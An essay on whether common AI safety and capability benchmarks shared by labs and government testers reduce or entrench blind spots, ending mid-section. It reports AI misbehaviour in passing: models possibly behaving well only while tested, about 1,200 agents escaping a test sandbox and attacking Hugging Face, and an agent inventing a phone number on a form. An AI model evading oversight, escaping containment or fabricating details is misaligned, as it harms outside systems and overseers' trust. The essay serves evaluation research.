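# Shared tests for AI models: do common benchmarks across labs and governments reduce or entrench blind spots?

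## What AI labs and governments can share when they test models

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and so do a few government institutes and independent organisations. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for bad behaviour by the model, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging its assigned work. Two testers sometimes put the same questions to a model with the same software, and sometimes each builds its own test from scratch.

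Whether AI labs and governments should agree on common tests depends largely on how that would affect blind spots. A blind spot is a dangerous ability or behaviour that a model has and that the tests in use do not reveal. Common tests might remove blind spots, because no tester would skip a check that the others know to be important. But if the common tests miss a dangerous ability or behaviour, every tester will miss it, and their agreement will look reassuring.

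### From task to release decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified tests how well models repair software, using 500 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the code and a description of the fault, then edits the code. It passes if the edited code passes unit tests, which are small automatic checks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers checked the problems, with three reviewing each one, and perhaps 5–10% still contain errors.

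In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, ran SWE-bench Verified on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The test involves repairing software. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to do this, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits within which it runs during a test. CAISI took its harness from Inspect, a free testing program (CAISI, 2026). The model reasoned, called a tool, read the result and repeated these steps, within a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). A different prompt or a larger budget might have produced a different score. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation, and a low score can result from poor elicitation as easily as from a weak model.

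DeepSeek V4 solved 74% of the problems, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. One benchmark result is limited evidence, so CAISI ran an evaluation suite, a collection of benchmarks and other tests that together support one judgement about a model. The suite had nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. CAISI combined the results using a method from the scoring of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities to the results and rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored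 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times DeepSeek's odds on any given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

All of this is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, if a model is very good at hacking or biology, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public, then test it again before deciding whether to release it. No release decision remained for DeepSeek V4, because its weights were already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies and governments rely partly on such tests for "highly consequential" decisions about release.

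A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The task was research work that gave the model an opportunity to do damage, the harness was a simulated workplace, and the result was the number of confirmed cases of sabotage, which was zero. UK AISI has since worked with Anthropic to run an improved version of the test on pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If the test had found sabotage, Anthropic could have disclosed it, tried to train it away, or postponed the release.

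The zero is harder to interpret than the 74%. A unit test shows whether a repair works, but deciding whether a model sabotaged an experiment takes judgement. In large-scale testing, that judgement usually falls to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers or actions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well only during the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns outside testers that a model's silence about being tested does not rule out awareness. Solving a hard task shows that a model can do it, but passing up an opportunity for sabotage in a simulation is much weaker evidence that the model would do the same in real use.

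Capability scores have their own problems. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores without raising ability. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps from developers and the public. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's suite, every model scored between 90% and 100%. SWE-bench Verified is also approaching saturation, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers are moving to a harder successor. A benchmark may also have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Keeping the questions secret or making them harder does not guarantee construct validity.

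### The layers at which testers can agree

"Using the same test" can mean at least six things.

- Testers can share the questions, as developers do when they all report a score on SWE-bench Verified.
- They can share software. UK AISI published its testing framework for anyone to use, and Souly and colleagues built their sabotage test on Petri, another open tool, while writing their own scenarios for it.
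- They can follow the same procedure: how to prompt the model, how many attempts to allow, how much computing to spend, how to grade. Best-practice documents, such as a draft on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, mostly work at this layer.
- They can report in the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a single schema and a public repository for results from many sources.
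- They can leave the testing to the same organisation, which may examine several companies' models with questions that no company has seen.
- They can act on the same threshold, meaning the result at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Two labs with identical scores on an identical test may still do different things, if one of them set the bar higher.

The tests of DeepSeek V4 show that agreement at one layer of testing settles little at the next. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, testers use the same questions but not the same procedure. CAISI notes that its scores there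 tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the general point that choices at every stage of running a benchmark can change the result.

Most of the six-month difference, though, seems to come from which benchmarks each side chose. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 7 on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed by 34 points on PortBench, a held-out test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and by 33 on a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access. It trailed by 39 on a hacking benchmark, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a subset of the tasks. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks based on the results. The gaps may differ because of contamination, or because DeepSeek V4 really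 is better at exam questions than at long practical jobs.

### Who does the testing

AI labs hold the models and decide who else may see them before release. The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

UK AISI tests models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its responsibilities, which include voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They also include ensuring American dominance of international standards, which may make it harder for other governments to agree on common tests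 with CAISSI. The EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Act's Code of Practice requires evidence that evaluation results are valid, hold up outside the test, and are reproducible.

These governments meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

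Outside government, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit tester. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to their unreleased models and free use of their products. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reports. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers work out shared practices. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. For example, NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark.

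### How much they share at present

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the best count of the benchmarks that developers share. Its hand-compiled dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains the 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading builders, seven Western and four Chinese, released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one model's announcement.

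These percentages understate the agreement because they count benchmarks, not how often builders use them. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and about three quarters of them cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The fifteenth most common benchmark appeared in only 16.0%. Builders therefore share a few common benchmarks, followed by a very long tail of less common ones. *Every Eval Ever* has a similar tail in its repository, where the entry with the most runs accounts for 3.53% of the total, and GPQA and IFEval (a test of following instructions) account for 2.03% each.

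Even within the core, builders disagree about what the tests are for. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a programming test, while others listed it under reasoning or agents. Builders also keep citing popular benchmarks after errors in them are reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with the published literature. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the dataset came after this report.

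The dataset contains no safety benchmarks, which is a large limitation for studying blind spots. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, which advertise what a model can do, and left out the model cards where developers usually report safety results. The 63.2% figure therefore mostly describes marketing and doesn't measure the share of safety tests that only one lab uses.

The evidence on safety tests is thinner and mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 against its own sample of benchmarks. Where developers tested for social bias, a benchmark named BBQ was either the only bias test or one of two. Bias testing was therefore much more concentrated than capability testing, although this finding is based on only three releases: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents, which are models that carry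 out tasks with tools, have many separate safety benchmarks, but many of these are similar. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 that test behaviour and found that 34 run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and 28 score by fixed rules. If dangerous behaviour appears only outside a sandbox, all 34 may miss it, even though their questions differ. These would be correlated misses, meaning that several tests fail to detect the same hazards more often than they would by chance. Some hazards also have almost no public tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier study that compared existing benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice and found substantial gaps.

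Governments have made the most progress on procedure. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 the members of the International Network agreed that testers should state their objective in advance, make their work repeatable and describe each evaluation separately. It also reports that the members and the industry representatives they met could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be. The Network's July 2026 guidance deals mainly with automated capability tests and leaves propensity evaluations for later. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not address a common threshold.

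Who runs the tests is still a matter of negotiation. In September 2026 the heads of six American companies signed a White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but no uniform rules set what the evaluator must do or how much time it gets. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, used the standard to disclose that it had four for OpenAI's Astra. Government testers also depend on labs' goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, only months after the two had worked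 together on the sabotage test.

There are three main views about what testers should share. The first is that every developer should face the same tests, run in the same way, so that results are comparable and no lab can leave out a test its model would fail. The second is that testers should build many separate tests and keep some of them secret, so that a dangerous model goes undetected only if every test misses it. The third is that testers should share their methods, software and reporting formats but write their own questions, so that outsiders can check how a result was produced and developers cannot train their models specifically to pass the tests.

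## The case for common tests run in the same way for every developer

The case for common tests often starts from the complaint that readers compare the scores companies report at launch, although the companies may have run the test differently. For example, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified on 477 of its 500 problems, while Anthropic came to use all 500. One researcher, who wrote OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), noticed many such differences and later proposed that outside organisations use one standard method to run every benchmark that companies cite at launch.

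Two heads of AI labs want agreement on more than procedure. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American standards body that would choose the tests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Frontier models would eventually have to pass those tests before release in the US. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked developers in democratic countries to establish "common safety standards" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Standards can cover much more than tests, but Amodei had argued for compulsory outside testing three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That testing would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks.

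Five arguments support these proposals. Some concern hazards that a lab never tested for, and others concern test results that nobody could interpret, which can leave a hazard just as hidden.

### Developers could not choose flattering tests

A developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish. It profits when the results look good and loses little by leaving a test out, because readers rarely notice what is missing. Published results are therefore likely to make the model look better than it is, even when every number is accurate. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that selective reporting can make a technically rigorous evaluation misleading, and that companies have strong incentives to game the audit process. If someone other than the developer sets the list of tests, readers can easily see when a result is missing.

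A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, but a low score is more convenient on a test of whether the model can help make a biological weapon. The easiest way to get a low score is to make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, by giving it few attempts and poor tools. So for dangerous abilities, developers need a common and demanding procedure as well as a common list of tests.

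Developers could also regain their freedom by choosing a lenient tester. Anthropic's proposed rules would require the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the rules include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this "evaluator shopping".

With these protections, common tests would expose hazards that a lab had not tested for or had found and kept quiet about, but only if those hazards were on the list.

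### Other people could interpret the scores

Suppose a lab's new model scores 40% on the lab's private hacking test. Nobody outside the lab can tell whether that score reflects the skill of a competent student or the ability to threaten banks. The score becomes useful if, on the same test run in the same way, a model that has been public for a year without much harm scores 10% and a model that criminals already use scores 38%. Much of a score's meaning comes from comparison with other scores, which requires the same questions and conditions. This is why CAIS runs every model in the same set-up on SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

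Comparisons over time also require a test that stays the same. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A similar rise on a hacking test would be an important warning, and a lab that changed its test with each new model could miss it.

Outsiders also need a reason to believe the numbers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

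Models can be compared without making the test questions public. Under the OpenAI researcher's proposal, a company could give a private test to an outside organisation, which would run it on several companies' models and publish only the scores. One candidate is Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model working as an agent. At present, a lab that finds bad behaviour in its own model with such a test may not know whether all other models behave the same way.

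### Developers could share the cost

Good tests take a lot of work to make and don't stay useful for long. OpenAI needed more than 5,000 expert reviews to pick the problems in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 candidates. It published the benchmark in August 2024 and announced about eighteen months later, in February 2026, that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI now favours tests like GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. It calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

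Each developer that builds its own test pays the full cost, and a small developer may not be able to hire the right experts. Pooled money could pay for one good test instead of several cheap ones. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the standards body's funding, partly because large-scale testing requires a lot of computing power. The body would also work with the US National Labs on tests relevant to national security. The OpenAI researcher prefers separate specialist organisations for fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, which would make their new tests available to everyone.

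This argument is strongest for hazards that a lab wants to test for but can't, because it lacks the biologists or the security clearances. It is weaker where several labs could each build a decent test. In that case, sharing one test reduces the number of independent attempts to find the hazard, unless somebody spends the savings on more tests.

### Reluctant developers would face a minimum

Testing takes time, and a developer racing its rivals falls behind while it tests. If the model is dangerous, other people bear most of the harm. Developers will therefore test less than the public would want, unless their rivals have to do the same testing. Clark uses the term "collective action problem" for the difficulty of slowing AI development when only one company slows down, and testing poses the same kind of problem.

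Developers can also learn from one another's failures. In July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. With a common minimum set of tests, a check devised after one company's accident would apply to every company's next model.

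Hassabis's minimum would apply to any sufficiently capable model from any country, whether or not its weights are public. It would exempt less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities.

How much a minimum set of tests adds depends on the developer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the major labs already test their models before release and use outside testers. He is more worried about whether the tests have any consequences, and he doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A fixed test run by an outsider is harder to game than a report the developer writes itself, although the developer can still train its model for the test.

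So the minimum matters most for hazards that a careless developer would never have looked for. But finding hazards doesn't ensure that they get fixed, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, points out in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). She wants outside testing to come with mandatory repairs and clearly assigned responsibilities, so that it doesn't become "a checkbox exercise".

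### More people could find a test's errors

Every large test contains mistakes, and people who run it on different models find different ones. A test's errors should therefore get fixed faster when many people use it than when a single lab keeps it to itself.

OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole benchmark was 5–10%.

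Most of the faults made the test too strict. In 35.5% of the examined problems, the unit tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could repair the software correctly and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

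Such faults make a model look less useful than it is on a coding benchmark, but on a hacking test they would make it look safer than it is. A lab might conclude from a low score that the model lacked the ability, when the test had rejected working attacks. This blind spot comes from misreading the result, not from failing to test for the hazard.

The example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified itself, so the audit came from the test's maker and not from one of its many users. The audit also came a year and a half after the benchmark's publication and took several rounds of expert work. FutureHouse's finding about wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam is a better example of an outsider catching errors, but many developers kept citing that benchmark. Wide use seems to make it more likely that someone will find a fault, but not to ensure that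 anyone acts on it.

This argument also conflicts with another part of Hassabis's plan. He wants the standards body to build held-out tests eventually, and outsiders cannot check questions they never see. The body would have to rely on its own reviewers to find errors in those tests, much as a lab does now with its private tests.

### How the testing would work

The OpenAI researcher's proposal is the most detailed about what would happen before a launch.

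1. At least a week before release, the company gives an outside organisation access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The checkpoint should be extremely similar to the version that the public will get.
2. The company tells the organisation which tests it would like.
3. The organisation runs them by its standard method. If the company wants its own harness or tools, the organisation runs the tests that way as well and reports both scores.
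4. The organisation publishes the results at launch, as it promised to do beforehand.

Until such organisations are ready, the labs would agree on how to run public benchmarks and publish a joint report with new scores for current and retired models. The standard method could change later, as car crash tests have, as long as the testers document each change and mark the old and new scores as not comparable.

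The second step undermines the first argument for common tests, because a company that selects its own tests can still leave out the ones its model would do badly on, even if an outsider runs the rest perfectly. Hassabis's plan avoids this because the standards body would set the assessment. The researcher's version therefore helps people interpret published results more than it helps uncover hazards that a lab has ignored. A required core of safety tests, with optional extras, would fix this with few drawbacks.

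The first step has problems too. The researcher concedes that it is hard to verify that the checkpoint matches the released model. A week may be enough for automated benchmarks, but it is much shorter than AEF-1's 20 business days. Hassabis would have labs share their models up to 30 days before release.

### Would one harness understate some models?

Developers train their models to work well with particular tools. A standard harness may suit one company's model and hamper another's, which would make the comparison unfair. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the hampered model's low score would also be falsely reassuring.

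The proposal deals with this by reporting two scores. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks in the standard harness and 50% in its developer's. The 30% is the score to compare with other models' scores in the standard harness, while the 50% is the better guide to what the model can do and what safeguards it needs. The gap between them gives a rough idea of how much of the model's ability the standard harness misses.

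The proposal works well for coding, where developers are eager to supply whatever harness gets the best score. It works badly for hacking or biology, because developers have no commercial reason to help raise the score and the second run is left up to them. For those tests, the outside organisation would have to make its own serious attempt to draw out each model's best performance. The procedure would then require the same effort for every model, though some settings could differ.

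### Why would companies join?

Companies benefit from vague comparisons, since each can announce an impressive number at launch. The OpenAI researcher acknowledges this but replies that the benefit lasts only while every company avoids outside testing. Once one company accepts it, that company can present itself as the transparent one, and its rivals' refusals start to look bad. Large customers could add to the pressure by refusing contracts for models that no outsider has tested.

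In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience, but one recent case fits. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have since given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

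Developers have also shown some interest in common testing itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But the argument for a minimum depends on the developers that would rather not join, and concern for reputation has little effect on a company that doesn't compete on safety. Getting those developers to take part probably requires a purchasing rule or a law.

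Even companies willing to cooperate have to worry about antitrust law. American law can treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight warn that a pact to slow AI development might count as one. They expect a court to be more lenient with companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. By that logic, agreeing on a test is legally safer than agreeing on the score at which everyone must hold a model back. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver for safety coordination, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before acting on safety.

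## The case for many separate tests, some of them secret

If a model had to pass common tests before release, as Hassabis proposes, its developer would have a strong reason to train it to pass them, which is not always the same as making it safe. Mistakes in the tests would also spread to everyone who relied on them, and hazards left off the agreed list would get little attention. These are three arguments for instead having many testers who each write their own tests and keep some of the questions secret.

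### Developers would train for the test

In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), a paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something, because people change their behaviour in response. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued similarly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a social statistic matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, police under pressure to reduce crime had recorded some offences as less serious ones. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

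Suppose that models which refuse 95% of a set of questions about weapons have so far been hard to misuse. A regulator makes 95% the condition for release, and a developer trains its next model on similar questions until it reaches 95%. The model may still answer one of these questions when someone presents it as chemistry homework. The score is then no longer a good measure of safety, which is Goodhart's problem. If the developer also moved staff from other safety work to raise the score, that is Campbell's problem.

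Keeping the questions secret helps, but less than one might expect. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that any task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic checker rewards its successes, so training now looks a lot like taking benchmarks. Some software, such as the Harbor platform, is used for both. A developer that knows a secret test's subject and format can therefore train on thousands of similar tasks without seeing a real question. Even if a developer never trains for the test, choosing between versions of its model by their scores will tend to favour versions that got lucky.

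This evidence suggests that the pressure to prepare for a test grows with the number of decisions that depend on it, though it doesn't establish how far scores have drifted from ability. If ten testers each use a different test, a developer has less to gain from preparing for any one of them, and making the model safer may become the easiest way to do well on all ten.

### One test's mistakes would become everyone's

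A farmer who plants a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. The usual worry about algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same algorithm, is similarly that a change in conditions will make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm when conditions don't change, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

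In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does a little better, with 65%, 20% and 15%.

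| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 44% | 88% |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% with the algorithm, 42.3% without | 89.8% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

When both firms use their own rankings, either can improve its chances by switching to the algorithm. The other firm then does slightly better by switching too, and both end up worse off than before. If the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last, neither firm can hire that person. With separate rankings, the second firm might have noticed the candidate even if the first did not.

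Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general. However accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm exists that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. The theorem assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. It also assumes that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

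The second condition has no counterpart in model testing. A firm that hires an excellent candidate takes that person away from its rival, but if UK AISI finds that a model can hack banks, CAISI can still make the same finding. Running the same test twice on the same model is therefore wasteful, but it doesn't make the first result worse.

The first condition is more relevant. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when it holds, a committee hiring two people should make a fresh ranking before its second hire rather than take the next name on its old list. A government that can afford two tests of a model is in a similar position. A second, independently written test may find more than a repeat of the best available one, provided the two don't miss the same things. But each institute acting alone has good reason to choose the best available test, so they could all end up using the same one without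 agreeing to share it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a certain kind of hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other theoretical models. For testing, the older worry about changed conditions seems more serious than Kleinberg and Raghavan's result. If a new generation of AI models learns to recognise the common test, every tester that relies on it will be fooled at about the same time.

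### Hazards off the list would get little attention

Someone has to decide which hazards a common set of tests covers, and that choice can become fixed before anyone knows whether it was right. Something similar happened with general AI benchmarks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticised researchers for treating a few datasets as measures of general ability. One was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 categories, more than 100 of them dog breeds. The paper's title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum of oddly sorted objects that claims to contain everything, then reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite dataset can represent general ability, and that a field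 that pursues high scores on one neglects whatever the dataset left out.

A common list of safety tests would probably start with hazards like the four Amodei named: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. These may well be the right places to start. But developers would assign their specialists to the hazards that the required tests cover, and no developer would fail for overlooking a hazard that wasn't on the list.

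Kapoor and colleagues make a current version of this argument, based on the kinds of task that benchmarks can include. Benchmarks favour tasks that a tester can specify exactly, grade automatically and run cheaply hundreds of times. The scores can overstate how well a model performs in real use, but they can also understate it, because an agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or runs out of budget. Understating is the worrying error when the test is for a dangerous ability. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single project in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run. Hundreds of tasks at that price would be too expensive for any benchmark.

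Kapoor and colleagues want testers to add open-world evaluations. These are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that a model attempts only once or a few times. People may help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. They then study its logs in detail instead of relying on a single score.

In their first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it. People had to intervene five times, but only once because of the agent's own failings, when it lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

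A benchmark would have recorded a success, but the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, even though it had asked for help with the login details. Nobody had set out to test for this, so a fixed list of checks would probably have missed it. The researchers noticed it only when they reviewed the logs later. They add that they had told the agent it would be judged on how much avoidable help it needed, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

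Others can't easily reproduce these evaluations, and the results can't reliably rank models, because they may vary more between runs of the same model than between models. Kapoor and colleagues accept these serious limits because they think standardisation is part of what keeps benchmarks from measuring frontier abilities well. They don't want to replace benchmarks, though. They favour varied tasks but ask testers to adopt shared norms for reporting: say what the test measures, record every human intervention, publish the logs and state the cost.

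### DualChem, a secret government test

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help with legitimate research or with causing harm. Chemists wrote them and PhD-level experts reviewed them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 frontier models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.

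Scale also tested people, and those with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without AI and about 48% with it. This is more direct evidence of danger than the models' own scores because it measures how much a model helps someone, but it doesn't show that those people could make a weapon.

The other main finding is that models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag writes that existing safety benchmarks often use openly harmful requests, so a model could do well on those and still help someone who asked an ambiguous question. If so, this separate test has found a weakness that the usual tests would miss.

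Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, explained the secrecy in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test rather than the subject. Scale therefore wanted questions that no model had seen. The company has an interest in this view, since Fenkell also said it could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about.

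Scale released a research paper and a file of results for the models it tested, and its announcement describes the subjects and how experts prepared the questions. But Scale keeps the questions themselves private. Sehwag gave FedScoop only a loose example, something like how to synthesise a protein. Outsiders can compare the models' scores, but they can't check whether the expected answers are right or whether a high-scoring model would really help someone cause harm.

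DualChem is secret, but it is also a common test, since every model answered the same 600 questions. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for those questions, but it does nothing about the monoculture problem. If the government came to rely on DualChem alone for chemistry, it would miss any hazard that DualChem missed. A second chemistry test by a different team would help catch those hazards.

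Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester normally has to send the questions there. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, instead lets developers submit models to a closed testing environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside organisations can contribute their own datasets, while NIST provides common metrics and scoring. The programme's first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety.

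### The costs, and what defenders can reply

Outsiders can't correct questions they never see, so an error in a secret test may go on making models look safe for years.

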